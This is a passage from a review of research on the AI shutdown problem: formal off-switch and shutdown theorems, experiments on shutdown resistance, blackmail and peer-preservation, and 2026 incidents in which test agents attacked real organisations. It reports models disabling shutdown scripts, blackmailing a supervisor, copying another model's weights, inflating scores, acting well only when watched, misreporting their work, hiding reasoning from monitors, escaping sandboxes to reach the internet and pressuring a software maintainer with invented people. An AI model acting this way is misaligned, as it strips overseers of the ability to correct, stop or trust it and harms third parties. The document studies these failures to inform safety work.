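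Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume, more realistically, that people err mostly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any pattern of beliefs and errors and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

A robot is sometimes right to refuse to defer. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, for example, shouldn't let the child switch it off. But a robot can be confident and wrong, and that is when people most need the off switch. A robot that learned more about its owner's wishes would become less willing to defer. At 95% confidence, it would defer only to someone who erred less than 5% of the time. Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then not know what to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot loses more value from this uncertainty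 when it has more actions to choose from.

The robot may also have other ways to learn what people want. Suppose it could disable the switch, read its owner's messages to find out whether the action is good, and then decide whether to take it. That would be worth 6, while deferring to an owner who errs 10% of the time would be worth 5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that a robot with information the human lacks can have a reason to act without asking, even if the human is perfectly rational. Suppose most requested restarts of a hospital's server would cause trouble, so a sensible administrator refuses them all. A robot that can see that a particular restart is safe would do more good by restarting the server without asking. But the administrator couldn't distinguish it from a robot that wrongly believed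 a restart was safe.

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) questions two of the game's assumptions. An AI agent might not value learning, and even one that did might not learn people's actual preferences. Soares and colleagues had earlier described an agent built to maximise people's internal satisfaction. It might be uncertain whether opiates or stimulants worked better and eager to find out, yet it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. Uncertainty keeps the off switch usable only if the agent considers the right answer possible and treats a person's objection as evidence for it.

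### Thornley's theorem

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher, avoided assuming any particular goal. He asked what would follow if an agent satisfied a few conditions that seem harmless or even necessary for useful work. In his model the agent can leave a shutdown button alone, make it less likely that someone presses the button, or make it more likely. Its choice affects nothing else. He assumes that:

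- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what other options are available.
- It thinks at least one step ahead and takes its own later choices into account.
- It doesn't care about tampering with the button for its own sake, only about what happens as a result.
- If it is indifferent between two outcomes, it doesn't mind probability shifting from one to the other.
- Its preferences are transitive, so if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
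- It prefers a higher chance of the outcome it prefers.

Thornley proves that such an agent will reliably try to prevent people from pressing the button if it prefers what happens when the button stays unpressed, and to get someone to press the button if it prefers what happens when the button is pressed.

Thornley also shows that a useful agent will rarely be indifferent between a short life and a long one, though it would be safe if it were. Consider an agent that discovers facts and prefers more of them to fewer. It can find between 0 and 5 facts in either a short life or a long one, which makes 36 pairings of a short life with a long one. Suppose it is indifferent between a short life with 3 facts and a long life with 2. Because it prefers more facts, it must then prefer a long life with 3 facts to a short life with 3. It can be indifferent in at most 6 of the 36 pairings, and it prefers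 one of the two lives in the rest.

Agents may also be willing to give something up to get the outcome they prefer. If the fact-finder would give up 50 facts now to gain 101 at the next step, it will also give up 50 facts now to prevent a shutdown that would make it lose the 101. More patient agents will give up more, and it is hard to get much use out of an impatient one.

Developers could instead train an agent to dislike tampering with the button, but Thornley doubts this would be reliable. An agent that had learned not to block the button might still hide its behaviour, make threats, build a decoy button or ask another agent to do the blocking. Training against each of these tricks might teach the agent to avoid only those tricks, without giving it a general aversion to tampering. Even a general aversion might be too weak when the agent came across an unusually good opportunity. Nobody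 understands AI systems well enough to rule out either problem.

### Preferences with gaps

Thornley's preferred solution is to design an agent that violates another assumption, completeness. Given any two options, an agent with complete preferences either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. People often have gaps in their preferences. Someone might have no preference between careers in law and music, and still have none after the law firm offers another £100 a year. If she had been exactly indifferent, the extra money would have made her prefer law.

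The proposal is to give an agent preferences only between lives of the same length. The fact-finder would prefer 5 facts to 4 if both lives were short or both were long, but it would have no preference in any of the 36 pairings of a short life with a long one. The argument that it must have a preference in at least 30 of them would no longer apply. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines this idea with an agent that, like the robot in the off-switch game, aims to satisfy human preferences.

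An agent that lacks a preference still has to do something. Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues (2026) therefore trained agents to choose at random between lives of different lengths. According to Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the agents moved around a grid collecting coins, and could press buttons that delayed their shutdown. The experimenters scored how evenly each agent spread its choices over the possible lengths $l$:

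$$\text{Neutrality} = -\sum_l \Pr(l) \log_2 \Pr(l)$$

An even split between two possible lengths scores 1, and a 90:10 split scores about 0.47. The second measure, usefulness, is the number of coins an agent collected as a share of the most it could have collected in a run of that length. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures.

### How far the theorems reach

David Thorstad accepts Thornley's mathematics but argues that it does little to support fears of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably permanent. He points out that such fears require the more specific claim that it is difficult to design a competent agent that shuts down on request, and doesn't try to prevent the request, when its actions would otherwise lead to one.

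Instrumental convergence doesn't establish that an AI would cause an existential catastrophe to avoid being switched off. Staying on may help an agent achieve one of its goals, but it may have others that count against resisting its operators. A catastrophe would also ruin many goals. For example, a robot can't fetch coffee for people if they are all dead. Thorstad argues that the pessimistic conclusion requires a further assumption, either that the agent places no value on human welfare or preferences, or that its other goals can often outweigh a catastrophe. He also finds shutdown experiments, such as those by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, too limited to support that assumption.

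Thorstad objects to Thornley's theorem using the example of his dog, which picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when he tells it to. The dog has an unconditional preference for eating it, but conditional on being told to drop it, the dog prefers to drop it. Thorstad thinks the theorem describes only the unconditional preferences of an agent that nobody has asked to shut down.

A request to shut down can change the agent's decision in two ways. First, it is evidence that carrying on may have terrible results, so an agent that wants to avoid them may now prefer to stop. Second, an agent that respects people's wishes will care whether it is ignoring an order, so it won't be indifferent to tampering with the button. Thornley argues that it may be hard to build agents that always do what people want. Thorstad replies that an agent could fall well short of that and still not cause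 a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

Thorstad also criticises a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár about situations an agent never met in training. They assume that the agent is equally likely to have learned any goal that would have earned full reward in training. For each of these goals that favours shutdown in a new situation, they construct others that fit the training just as well but favour staying on. If there are ten such alternatives for each goal that favours shutdown, the chance of the agent shutting down is at most 1 in 11. Thorstad thinks the assumption is implausible because models generalise from what they learn. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. That seems right, but models don't always generalise as their developers expect, as the system that ignored the moved coin showed.

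Thorstad also objects that the proposed remedy can make an agent achieve much less. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short life, or press a button that delays its shutdown and collect 100. An ordinary agent presses the button and gets 100. An agent that chooses between the two lengths at random gets 50.5 on average, yet it has a perfect usefulness score because it collects as many coins as possible for each length of life. The loss grows without limit as the long life becomes more valuable. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from what people ordinarily mean by usefulness.

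Thornley could fairly reply that this drawback is partly intended. Operators worry about an agent that extends its own running time whenever it would gain by doing so, and they can always choose to run it for longer themselves. The drawback is harder to defend when staying on is part of the job, since operators would not want a delivery robot to be neutral about charging its battery.

Thorstad's distinction between conditional and unconditional preferences is good, but it leaves some of the problem unsolved. A dog that drops food on command may learn to eat behind the sofa, where nobody will see it and give the command. An agent that sincerely respected its operators' wishes wouldn't avoid commands in this way. But developers would have to train that respect into it and then confirm that it was general and strong enough, which is the difficulty Thornley raised about an aversion to tampering.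 Thorstad also relies on the off-switch game to claim that a request would change the agent's beliefs, although he notes that Neth disputes it.

He sets the bar at existential catastrophe because he is criticising arguments about existential risk. Operators also need to stop systems that are doing much less damage, such as deleting a company's records, which an agent could do without frustrating most of its own goals.

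### Making shutdown the goal

If an agent will inevitably care about its off switch, developers could make it want to press the switch. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose an AI whose only final goal is to shut down. People would keep the switch out of its reach and let it shut down after it had done useful work. If they worried that it might learn to hack, for example, they could lock the switch in a safe that only a skilled hacker could open. An AI that acquired the skill would use it to shut down rather than to harm anyone.

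They argue that shutdown is much easier to define than human flourishing. As a goal, shutdown also has a natural end. An AI built to make a thousand paperclips may keep using resources to check that it has succeeded, because some chance of error always remains, whereas an AI that has shut down can't do anything more.

In Conitzer's design, the AI's primary goal is to be shut down, and useful work is its fallback. The AI sits inside two nested sandboxes, with a simple, fast shutdown button between them. The outer sandbox is as strong as possible, while the inner one is deliberately weak, so that an AI with any worrying ability could reach the button. For example, developers could tell the AI about a public website and shut the AI down as soon as anyone visited the site. If the AI gained free access to the internet, or learned to manipulate people into visiting websites for it, it could trigger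 its own shutdown at once.

Conitzer lists many ways this could fail. The AI might shut itself down by blowing up the world, or first create other powerful AIs to make sure it stayed off. It might delay shutdown while it made conditions more favourable for its plan. An AI whose goal is to press the button might find a way to press it without shutting down, and one whose goal is simply to shut down might choose a worse method than the button. Conitzer suggests making the goal "to press the button and thereby shut itself down", but an AI may not learn exactly the goal its developers specify. For instance, earlier training to complete every task might lead it to postpone shutdown until it had finished the fallback task, possibly by making major changes in the world.

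People could also undermine the design. After the AI shut itself down, its developers might restart it with a stronger inner sandbox, and keep doing so until it had a dangerous ability and no way to reach the button. Or the world might come to depend on an AI that had tried for years to shut itself down before it succeeded. A smaller worry is that the AI would spend time trying to escape instead of working, though Conitzer expects that developers could prevent this.

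He sketches an informal proof that developers using this method would never create a dangerous AI, mainly to expose what it has to assume:

1. Any AI with a dangerous ability could already have reached the button at some lower level of ability.
2. Developers will test an AI at an intermediate level before they build a dangerous one.
3. That AI will immediately press the button.
4. Developers will then stop building stronger AIs.

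Conitzer calls these assumptions rather strong. Developers would have to anticipate every dangerous ability, and progress would have to be gradual enough for them to test the intermediate AI. Competing companies would also have to abandon a product just when it has become more capable. He therefore offers the method as an addition to other safeguards and warns against treating it as a reason to rush ahead.

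Soares and colleagues' worry about an agent that misbehaves to get itself switched off applies here too. Goldstein and Robinson think it is less serious than it looks, partly because people who noticed such an attempt could let the AI shut down, which would work if they noticed before the damage was done. Goldstein and Robinson also admit that their design doesn't help much with an AI that pretends to be safe during tests.

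### Whether trained models are like these agents

A very small trained agent can behave much as the theory predicts. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) simulates a "child" agent that earns its own reward while a "mother" supervises and interrupts it. The theory predicted that a child able to disable the mother would do so unless its reward for caring about her was at least about 82% of its own reward. In versions where the mother corrected the child, it almost never switched her off. In versions where she told it to stop, it frequently switched her off in all five training runs when its own reward was high enough. The reward for caring would therefore have to rise with whatever else the agent could gain.

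Today's large models are much less orderly than the agents in these formal models. Conitzer points out that the goal in a prompt is only one influence on what a model does. A model's preferences may change with the wording of a question, and they may be intransitive or have unintended gaps. Thornley claims only that some future agents might act as if they had beliefs and preferences of the kind he describes.

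If current models don't meet the theorems' assumptions, the theorems don't predict that they will resist shutdown, but developers can't take this as evidence that they will accept it. An agent has to violate at least one of Thornley's assumptions to avoid his conclusion, and a model with inconsistent preferences may violate several in ways that don't make it accept shutdown reliably. For example, a model whose preferences depended on the wording of its instructions might accept shutdown under one prompt and resist it under another.

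Training may also make agents match Thornley's assumptions more closely. Developers who reward an agent for finishing long tasks also reward it for planning ahead and for choosing the options most likely to succeed, which are two of those assumptions. That training doesn't require the agent to be uncertain about its goal or neutral about how long it runs, so developers would have to train those traits separately and test whether the agent had acquired them.

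## Experiments on whether models accept shutdown and keep to their limits

Researchers can test how trained models respond to a shutdown by interrupting them during a task. In the largest study of this kind, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen language models. Each model worked in a sandbox on a list of simple maths problems, running a command to fetch each one. Partway through, a notice warned that the next use of the command would shut the machine down. A model that complied would run the command anyway, leaving the list unfinished. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it got round the shutdown and answered more problems.

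The shutdown script sat inside the sandbox, where the model could change it. The experiment therefore tests whether a model will interfere with a switch it can reach, not whether it could defeat one that its operators had put outside the sandbox.

### How much the wording matters

When given no instruction about shutdown, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted it in 88% to 95% of trials. Schlatter and colleagues then told the models, in weaker or stronger terms, to allow the shutdown. They put this instruction either in the user prompt, which sets the task, or in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions. The results below come from accounts of the study by Thorstad, by BlueDot (which runs AI safety courses) and by Live Science, in *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*.

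| Model | Instruction about shutdown | Place | Resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, GPT-5, Grok 4 | None | – | 88–95% |
| GPT-5 | Allow it | User prompt | 0% |
| o3 | Allow it | User prompt | 2% |
| Grok 4 | Allow it | User prompt | 72% |
| Grok 4 | Allow it even if it interferes with the task | User prompt | 67% |
| Grok 4 | Allow it ahead of any other instruction | User prompt | 2% |
| o4-mini | Allow it even if the task is unfinished | System prompt | 23% |
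| Grok 4 | Allow it ahead of any other instruction | Probably system prompt | 97% |

The 97% is the highest rate of interference that Schlatter and colleagues report for any model explicitly told not to interfere with shutdown (95% confidence interval: 96% to 98%). In another set of trials, a similar instruction reduced Grok 4's rate to 2%. The placement of the instruction most likely explains the difference, because the researchers found that models were consistently less likely to obey it when it was in the system prompt. This surprised them, and it is a problem for developers, who would normally use the system prompt for rules that must hold whatever the user asks.

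Stricter wording usually helped. Futurism reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 showed no meaningful resistance when the order was as strict as possible. But in one set of trials, Grok 4's resistance rose from 93% to 97% under the stricter order.

### Ambiguity or self-preservation

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, proposed that the results came from conflicting instructions. The models were told to finish the problems and to accept the shutdown, but were not clearly told which came first. Some press reports instead took the results as a sign that AI models were developing a will to survive.

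Rajamanoharan and Nanda, who work on interpretability at Google DeepMind, rebuilt the experiment for Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran 1,000 trials of each version. They used a stricter standard than Schlatter and colleagues, counting the model as complying only if it asked for the next problem immediately after the notice. Stopping to save its answers counted as a failure. Gemini complied in 7% of trials without an instruction about shutdown, and in 84% when the user prompt told it to allow one. Some of the failures came from Gemini stopping work altogether, believing this was how to comply. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda rewrote the prompt to put the shutdown ahead of every other instruction and to tell the model to keep requesting problems, compliance rose to 100%.

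The researchers then tried to make Gemini resist again by adding that the shutdown would wipe the model and that a newer one would replace it, but Gemini still complied every time. o3 and o4-mini also complied every time under the same two prompts, in 500 trials each. The final test used the original instructions but sent the shutdown order only after the model had submitted its answers, and all three models complied every time. A drive to stay on for its own sake should have led some of them to resist here too.

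Gemini's written reasoning supports this explanation. When it failed to comply, its reasoning repeatedly mentioned the need to finish the task or save its progress. In a third of the failures, the reasoning also mentioned that the shutdown notice might be part of the puzzle. This rose to 89% of the failures in which the prompt had warned about a shutdown. In the discussion below the post, one of the researchers compared the situation to an escape room where a voice announces that taking the key will end the game early. Most players would assume that the announcement is part of the game. A reader instead compared it to a maths quiz where you have been told to give up your pen if anybody comes to take it, and few people would hide the pen. Because both comparisons fit the set-up, it is not a good basis for conclusions about motives.

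The two research groups disagree less than the headlines suggested. According to Live Science, the Palisade Research team behind the original study thought the most likely cause was reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards success, where some models may learn to put finishing tasks ahead of following instructions carefully. Both groups' explanations therefore concern completing tasks rather than survival. They still differ on how fully clear wording solves the problem. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's clarified prompts in their own set-up and found them less effective than their own prompt. That prompt both ranked the shutdown first and explained how to comply, so either change could account for its success.

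It is less clear whether the more mundane explanation, that models avoid shutdown in order to finish their tasks, should reassure anybody. One reader objected that this is exactly what the coffee argument predicts. On this view, a developer can forbid each unwanted shortcut in the prompt, but the same reasoning will produce others that nobody has thought to forbid. One of the researchers answered that a goal that comes from the prompt is much easier to control than one that a model carries from task to task, because a developer can write into the same prompt that certain limits always come first.

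That answer is right about the models that obeyed. If an order to put shutdown first works, it is an easy safeguard and operators should use it. But it works only where somebody foresaw the conflict, and even a clear order can fail almost completely, as it did with Grok 4. Rajamanoharan and Nanda don't claim that their wording would work in other settings, and they think the results are consistent with a mild preference for staying on. They treat the original finding as evidence of future accidents in which an agent does harm because its instructions didn't cover its situation.

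### Repeating the experiment, and reasons not to generalise

A participant in a one-week BlueDot project reproduced both results with Palisade's published code. o4-mini resisted in about 15% of 100 runs, although the system prompt asked it to allow shutdown. The confidence interval was 8% to 22%, which is compatible with Palisade's 20.9% to 26.1%. With wording modelled on Google DeepMind's, o4-mini resisted in none of 100 runs, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. The replication is useful confirmation, but it covers only one small model in the same environment.

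Thorstad gives four reasons for not treating the study as evidence that future systems would resist shutdown in a catastrophe. Nothing important was at stake in the task, so it reveals little about what a model would do if carrying on meant serious harm. It was one study of one kind of task, and philosophers of science warn against drawing broad conclusions from such studies. The resistance came largely from Grok 4, which researchers already considered unusually risky, and he thinks most of the results for the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. Finally, clearer instructions removed the resistance in Google DeepMind's trials.

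His best point is about stakes, but it also supports the opposite conclusion. A model with nothing to gain beyond finishing a few sums still disabled the shutdown, and a longer or more valuable job might give it more reason to. His claim about Grok 4 holds for the trials in which the user prompt asked for compliance. Without that request, o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4 did, and o4-mini resisted in nearly a quarter of trials even when the system prompt contained a request. An operator who left out the request, or put it in the system prompt instead of the user prompt, would have had trouble with several models.

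Google DeepMind's trials can't show that telling a model the reason for a shutdown makes it comply, which is another conclusion Thorstad draws from them. Rajamanoharan and Nanda added the news about a replacement to a prompt that was already producing full compliance, so at most they found that giving the reason didn't reduce compliance.

### A robot dog and a fictional affair

Palisade Research's *Technical Report* also describes a version of the experiment with a robot. A language model controlled a robot dog, saw through its camera, and had to patrol a room that contained a large red button labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN". After seeing a person press the button, the model interfered with the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials with the real robot and in 52 of 100 simulated ones. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown made interference less common in the simulation but did not eliminate it.

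The demonstration shows that the behaviour doesn't depend on maths problems or on a notice in text. It is weak evidence of how often the behaviour occurs, because 3 out of 10 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The model could also rewrite the code that carried out the shutdown, and a power switch on the dog's back would have removed that option.

In the best-known experiment, Lynch and colleagues (2025) gave models access to the emails of a fictional company. As Thorstad recounts it, Claude 4 could learn from the emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

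Lynch and colleagues found that most models still resorted to blackmail when the prompt gave them no explicit goal and the emails stated that their replacement would have the same goals, so an unfinished task doesn't fully explain the behaviour. Some models wrote that they doubted the statement about the replacement, and some wrote that self-preservation was critical. The researchers could not tell whether the models wanted to survive, reasoned badly or suspected that the set-up was a test.

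Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that a Google DeepMind team attributed earlier findings of blackmail and sabotage largely to language in the prompts that stressed how important the model's goal was. Without such language, the behaviour nearly disappeared, and the team noted that companies almost never use it in their prompts. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that models with no explicit goal also resorted to blackmail. Both findings may be correct for the models and scenarios tested, in which case small differences in how a scenario is set up can change the result.

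The scenario also leaves the model with unusually few options. It contains a deadline, a secret and a person whom the secret would hurt, which readers of fiction would recognize as a setup for blackmail. Language models are trained on a great deal of fiction, so the model may be following a familiar plot. An agent that did this with real email would still send real threats, but the rate of blackmail in the scenario is a poor guide to the rate in ordinary offices.

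### Protecting other models

If models resisted shutdown only to finish their tasks, they should have no reason to save another model when the task requires its shutdown. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) found that all eight models tested sometimes did so. In the paper's scenarios, a model had to assess a second model's work or manage the files on a server that held the second model's weights. Doing the job properly would lead to the second model's shutdown or deletion. Nobody asked the first model to prevent this, and it had information only about its past interactions with the second.

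The models inflated scores, disabled the shutdown mechanism, copied weights to another server, or behaved properly only when told that people were watching. According to Kahn, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown in 99.7% of trials when it had worked well with the other model, and Gemini 3 Pro copied the weights in up to 97%. Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused the task, calling the shutdown unethical and arguing that the other model deserved an appeal. An operator can at least see a refusal and give the task to someone else.

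Gemini 3 Pro was also more likely to disable its own shutdown when the scenario included a second model, doing so in 31% of trials compared with 1% without one. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that her team's prompts did not stress the importance of the task, so Google DeepMind's explanation of the earlier results doesn't readily apply to these. She said the team did not know why the models behaved this way. Possible reasons include role-playing, imitating their training text, and applying too broadly what safety training taught them about avoiding harm.

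*Peer preservation in LLMs* (2026) independently repeated the study's main tests on five of the models. The effect had the same direction in most scenarios, but not the same size. Results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. When Potter and colleagues reran Gemini 3 Flash in their own unchanged set-up, their results also differed from those they had published. Google may have changed the model in the meantime, but outsiders cannot check.

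The replication then replaced the second model with a human employee who would lose his job over a low score. The models protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI. This counts against the most alarming interpretation, that AI systems side with each other against people. It fits better with a general reluctance to get a colleague into trouble, which is still a poor trait in an inspector.

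Across three successive stages in the training of one open model, OLMo-3-7B, the total rate of misbehaviour barely changed (16.3%, 17.5% and 15.1%), but the mix of kinds of misbehaviour changed considerably. The rate of copying weights fell from 9.1% to 2.8%, while the rate of behaving well only under observation rose from 0.7% to 5.0%. A developer who had tested only for copied weights would have concluded that training had removed most of the problem. The result comes from one model with 7 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems, and a second language model did some of the scoring, so the pattern needs checking elsewhere.

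### Agents on the open internet

Besides accepting shutdown, agents need to respect other limits, including the boundary of their assigned task. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered by accident how agents would treat that boundary. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a routine evaluation in which seven models attempted hacking challenges on simulated networks. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

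Agents acted against real people or organisations 19 times, across 10 of the 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but said the margin was narrow in several cases.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
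| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five others | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 overstepped in about a fifth of its runs, but the true rate for such tasks could be quite different because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and materials for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. Most of the actions came from a single long sequence.

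The dispute over ambiguous instructions arises here too. OpenAI points out that the prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but did not specify what they could use the internet for. In some runs AISI had also misconfigured the task, and the agent wrongly treated it as impossible to complete within the rules. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, said that AISI had accidentally attacked other companies, which rightly places the legal and practical responsibility on AISI. Yet some agents behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended, and a human security tester would not need a written rule against inventing people to deceive a stranger.

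AISI can't tell when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, and calls the evidence so far mixed.

The incident shows how much the operators had left to the model's judgment. It doesn't show that the isolation was weak, because no agent broke out of its sandbox. AISI lacked monitoring built to follow the agents as they worked. The activity began on 25 July, but the first alert came on 28 July. AISI ended every run within an hour of that alert.

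### Two verdicts on GPT-6 Astra

Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in an AISI test with simulated targets, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol or the older GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks. Such attacks insert malicious code into software that other people rely on.

OpenAI's own tests suggested the opposite. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, compares how well Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol respect restrictions. OpenAI ran most of these tests without the public version's safeguards.

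| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a safety reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way past a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked the test's own infrastructure during very hard tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions from other agents | 52% | 0% |
| Caused an unwanted outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same, with rules on when to ask for approval | 8.0% | 3.0% |

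OpenAI's table gave no reason to expect AISI's result. The two sets of tests put the models in different situations, which may explain the reversal. In its test with very hard tasks, OpenAI planted a shortcut inside the evaluation. OpenAI's training penalises cheating in general, so Astra may have learned to recognise such shortcuts better than the kind of temptation AISI offered.

The office tests also bear on the dispute about instructions. Rules about when to ask for approval cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unwanted outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%. They made little difference to Astra, whose rate was already near its minimum. Clear instructions seem to help most with models that behave badly without them.

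OpenAI also simulated its own staff using both models. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that across 54,218 tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. In one flagged case Astra used a credential to read private messages, and in another it bypassed a safeguard on live software. This test is the most informative of the set about everyday use because it copies real work.

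However, OpenAI identified misbehaviour by examining the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before it answers. OpenAI also found that Astra has more control over this text than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Some of the fall from 73 to 34 could therefore come from misbehaviour that the method no longer detects. The other tests mostly score what the model did, which makes a real improvement more likely, but its size is uncertain.

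### The model that OpenAI held back

Progress on these tests did not carry over to the next model. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and how it reported its work to users.

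The model had improved in another respect, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. It was less prone to give up before finishing a task, and Jain said the balance between persistence and staying within limits was hard to find. This fits Palisade's guess about its shutdown results. If training rewards an agent for getting past obstacles, the agent has to learn separately that a locked door, a refusal or a shutdown notice is a different kind of obstacle from a bug in its code.

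This case is encouraging for those who think control is feasible, because OpenAI tested a model before release, found a fault and withheld the model at some commercial cost. But the press accounts contain no failure rates, so outsiders can't judge how bad the fault was or whether a rival's released models would pass the same test. OpenAI did not know what had caused the decline and planned to investigate. The decision also protected only customers, since OpenAI's staff had to run the model to find the problem.

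### From staged tests to real use

Staged tests are useful for refuting general claims. The shutdown experiments showed that language models do not always accept being switched off, and AISI's runs showed that safety training alone does not always keep agents away from strangers. Tests can also compare two models or two prompts under the same conditions, which is how researchers discovered that adding a few words to the prompt removes most shutdown resistance.

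The percentages from these experiments don't carry over to ordinary use. Researchers choose situations in which misbehaviour is likely, because otherwise they would need a huge number of trials to see any. OpenAI picked the hardest hacking problems for its test of cheating, and it repeatedly revised another test, which used messages from other agents, until it provoked the behaviour. A 55% failure rate in such a test doesn't mean that the model cheats on half of the work customers give it.

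A model's suspicion that it is being tested can skew the results in either direction. The usual worry is that models behave better when they detect a test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 apparently did. In the maths experiment, suspicion seems to have made Gemini behave worse, because it treated the shutdown notice as a puzzle to solve. An operator therefore can't assume that a model will behave worse, or better, in real use than it did in a test.

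A low failure rate in tests can also mean many failures in use. Rajamanoharan and Nanda saw no failures in 1,000 trials, but a model that failed 0.3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of passing such a test. At that rate, a company's agents would refuse about 30 of every 10,000 shutdown orders they received. Astra's 34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks come to more than 600 per million tasks. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the agents could access at the time and how soon somebody noticed.

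The models in the shutdown study are also more than a year old. The results for GPT-5, o3 and Grok 4 don't show whether their successors would accept shutdown, and a newer model from the same company can be worse at keeping to its limits, as GPT-6.1 Astra was compared with GPT-6 Astra. Developers would have to test every new model, and test again whenever they change one already in use. They could also move the switch out of the agent's reach, which would make the test results matter less.

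## Incidents in which AI agents acted outside their limits

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI had put the agents in sandboxes without direct internet access, and nobody had asked them to attack a real company. OpenAI took nine days to discover that its agents were responsible. The case is unusually well documented because OpenAI published a detailed timeline and let outside researchers read the agents' written reasoning.

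The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, to measure the models' full ability. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and most or all of the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

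### Six weeks of warnings

OpenAI's technical report traces the trouble to training runs in May. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a file for its task used a shared service, which supplied agents with software packages, to leave a note asking other agents for the file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, which turned the service into a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. On 26 May, agents first reached the internet by a route that OpenAI had not intended. Employees noticed the board and the forbidden internet access around that time.

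| Date | Warning | OpenAI's response | Timing relative to the intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Staff saw an agent using the board, and forbidden internet access | The leaders of the July response did not know about the board | About 6 weeks before |
| 27 June | A security tool detected scanning of the internal network | On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and let the test continue | 14 days before |
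| 5 July | An alert followed an outage that the agents had caused | Staff took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July | 6 days before |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected | 5 days after it began |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual use of internal accounts | Staff stopped the tests that day | 8 days after it began |

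The alert that finally led OpenAI to stop the tests came on 19 July, 54 days after the first unintended internet access. Some of its staff had seen the problem almost immediately, and a security tool had raised an alarm after 32 days, so most of the delay came after someone had noticed the problem.

The decision of 27 June is the hardest to excuse. Responders had already worked out that ExploitGym agents were using the board and moving through the network, but they advised that nobody needed to stop the run. Hacking tests are meant to produce suspicious activity, which may be why this didn't alarm them. Eight days later, the leaders handling the outage did not know the board existed.

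The repair of 5 and 6 July failed quickly. Staff revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the weaknesses they had found and rebuilt the service, which also erased the messages. Agents were back on the internet about 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online, and by that evening they had started a new board.

Erasing the messages had not changed the model. Some of the agents ran on a model that had trained while the first board existed, and OpenAI later found that training had rewarded related behaviour. In one exercise, an agent that had to recreate a program without seeing the original obtained the original, copied it and received the reward. OpenAI also found that this kind of probing became more common over one of the model's training runs.

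### Why hundreds of agents joined in

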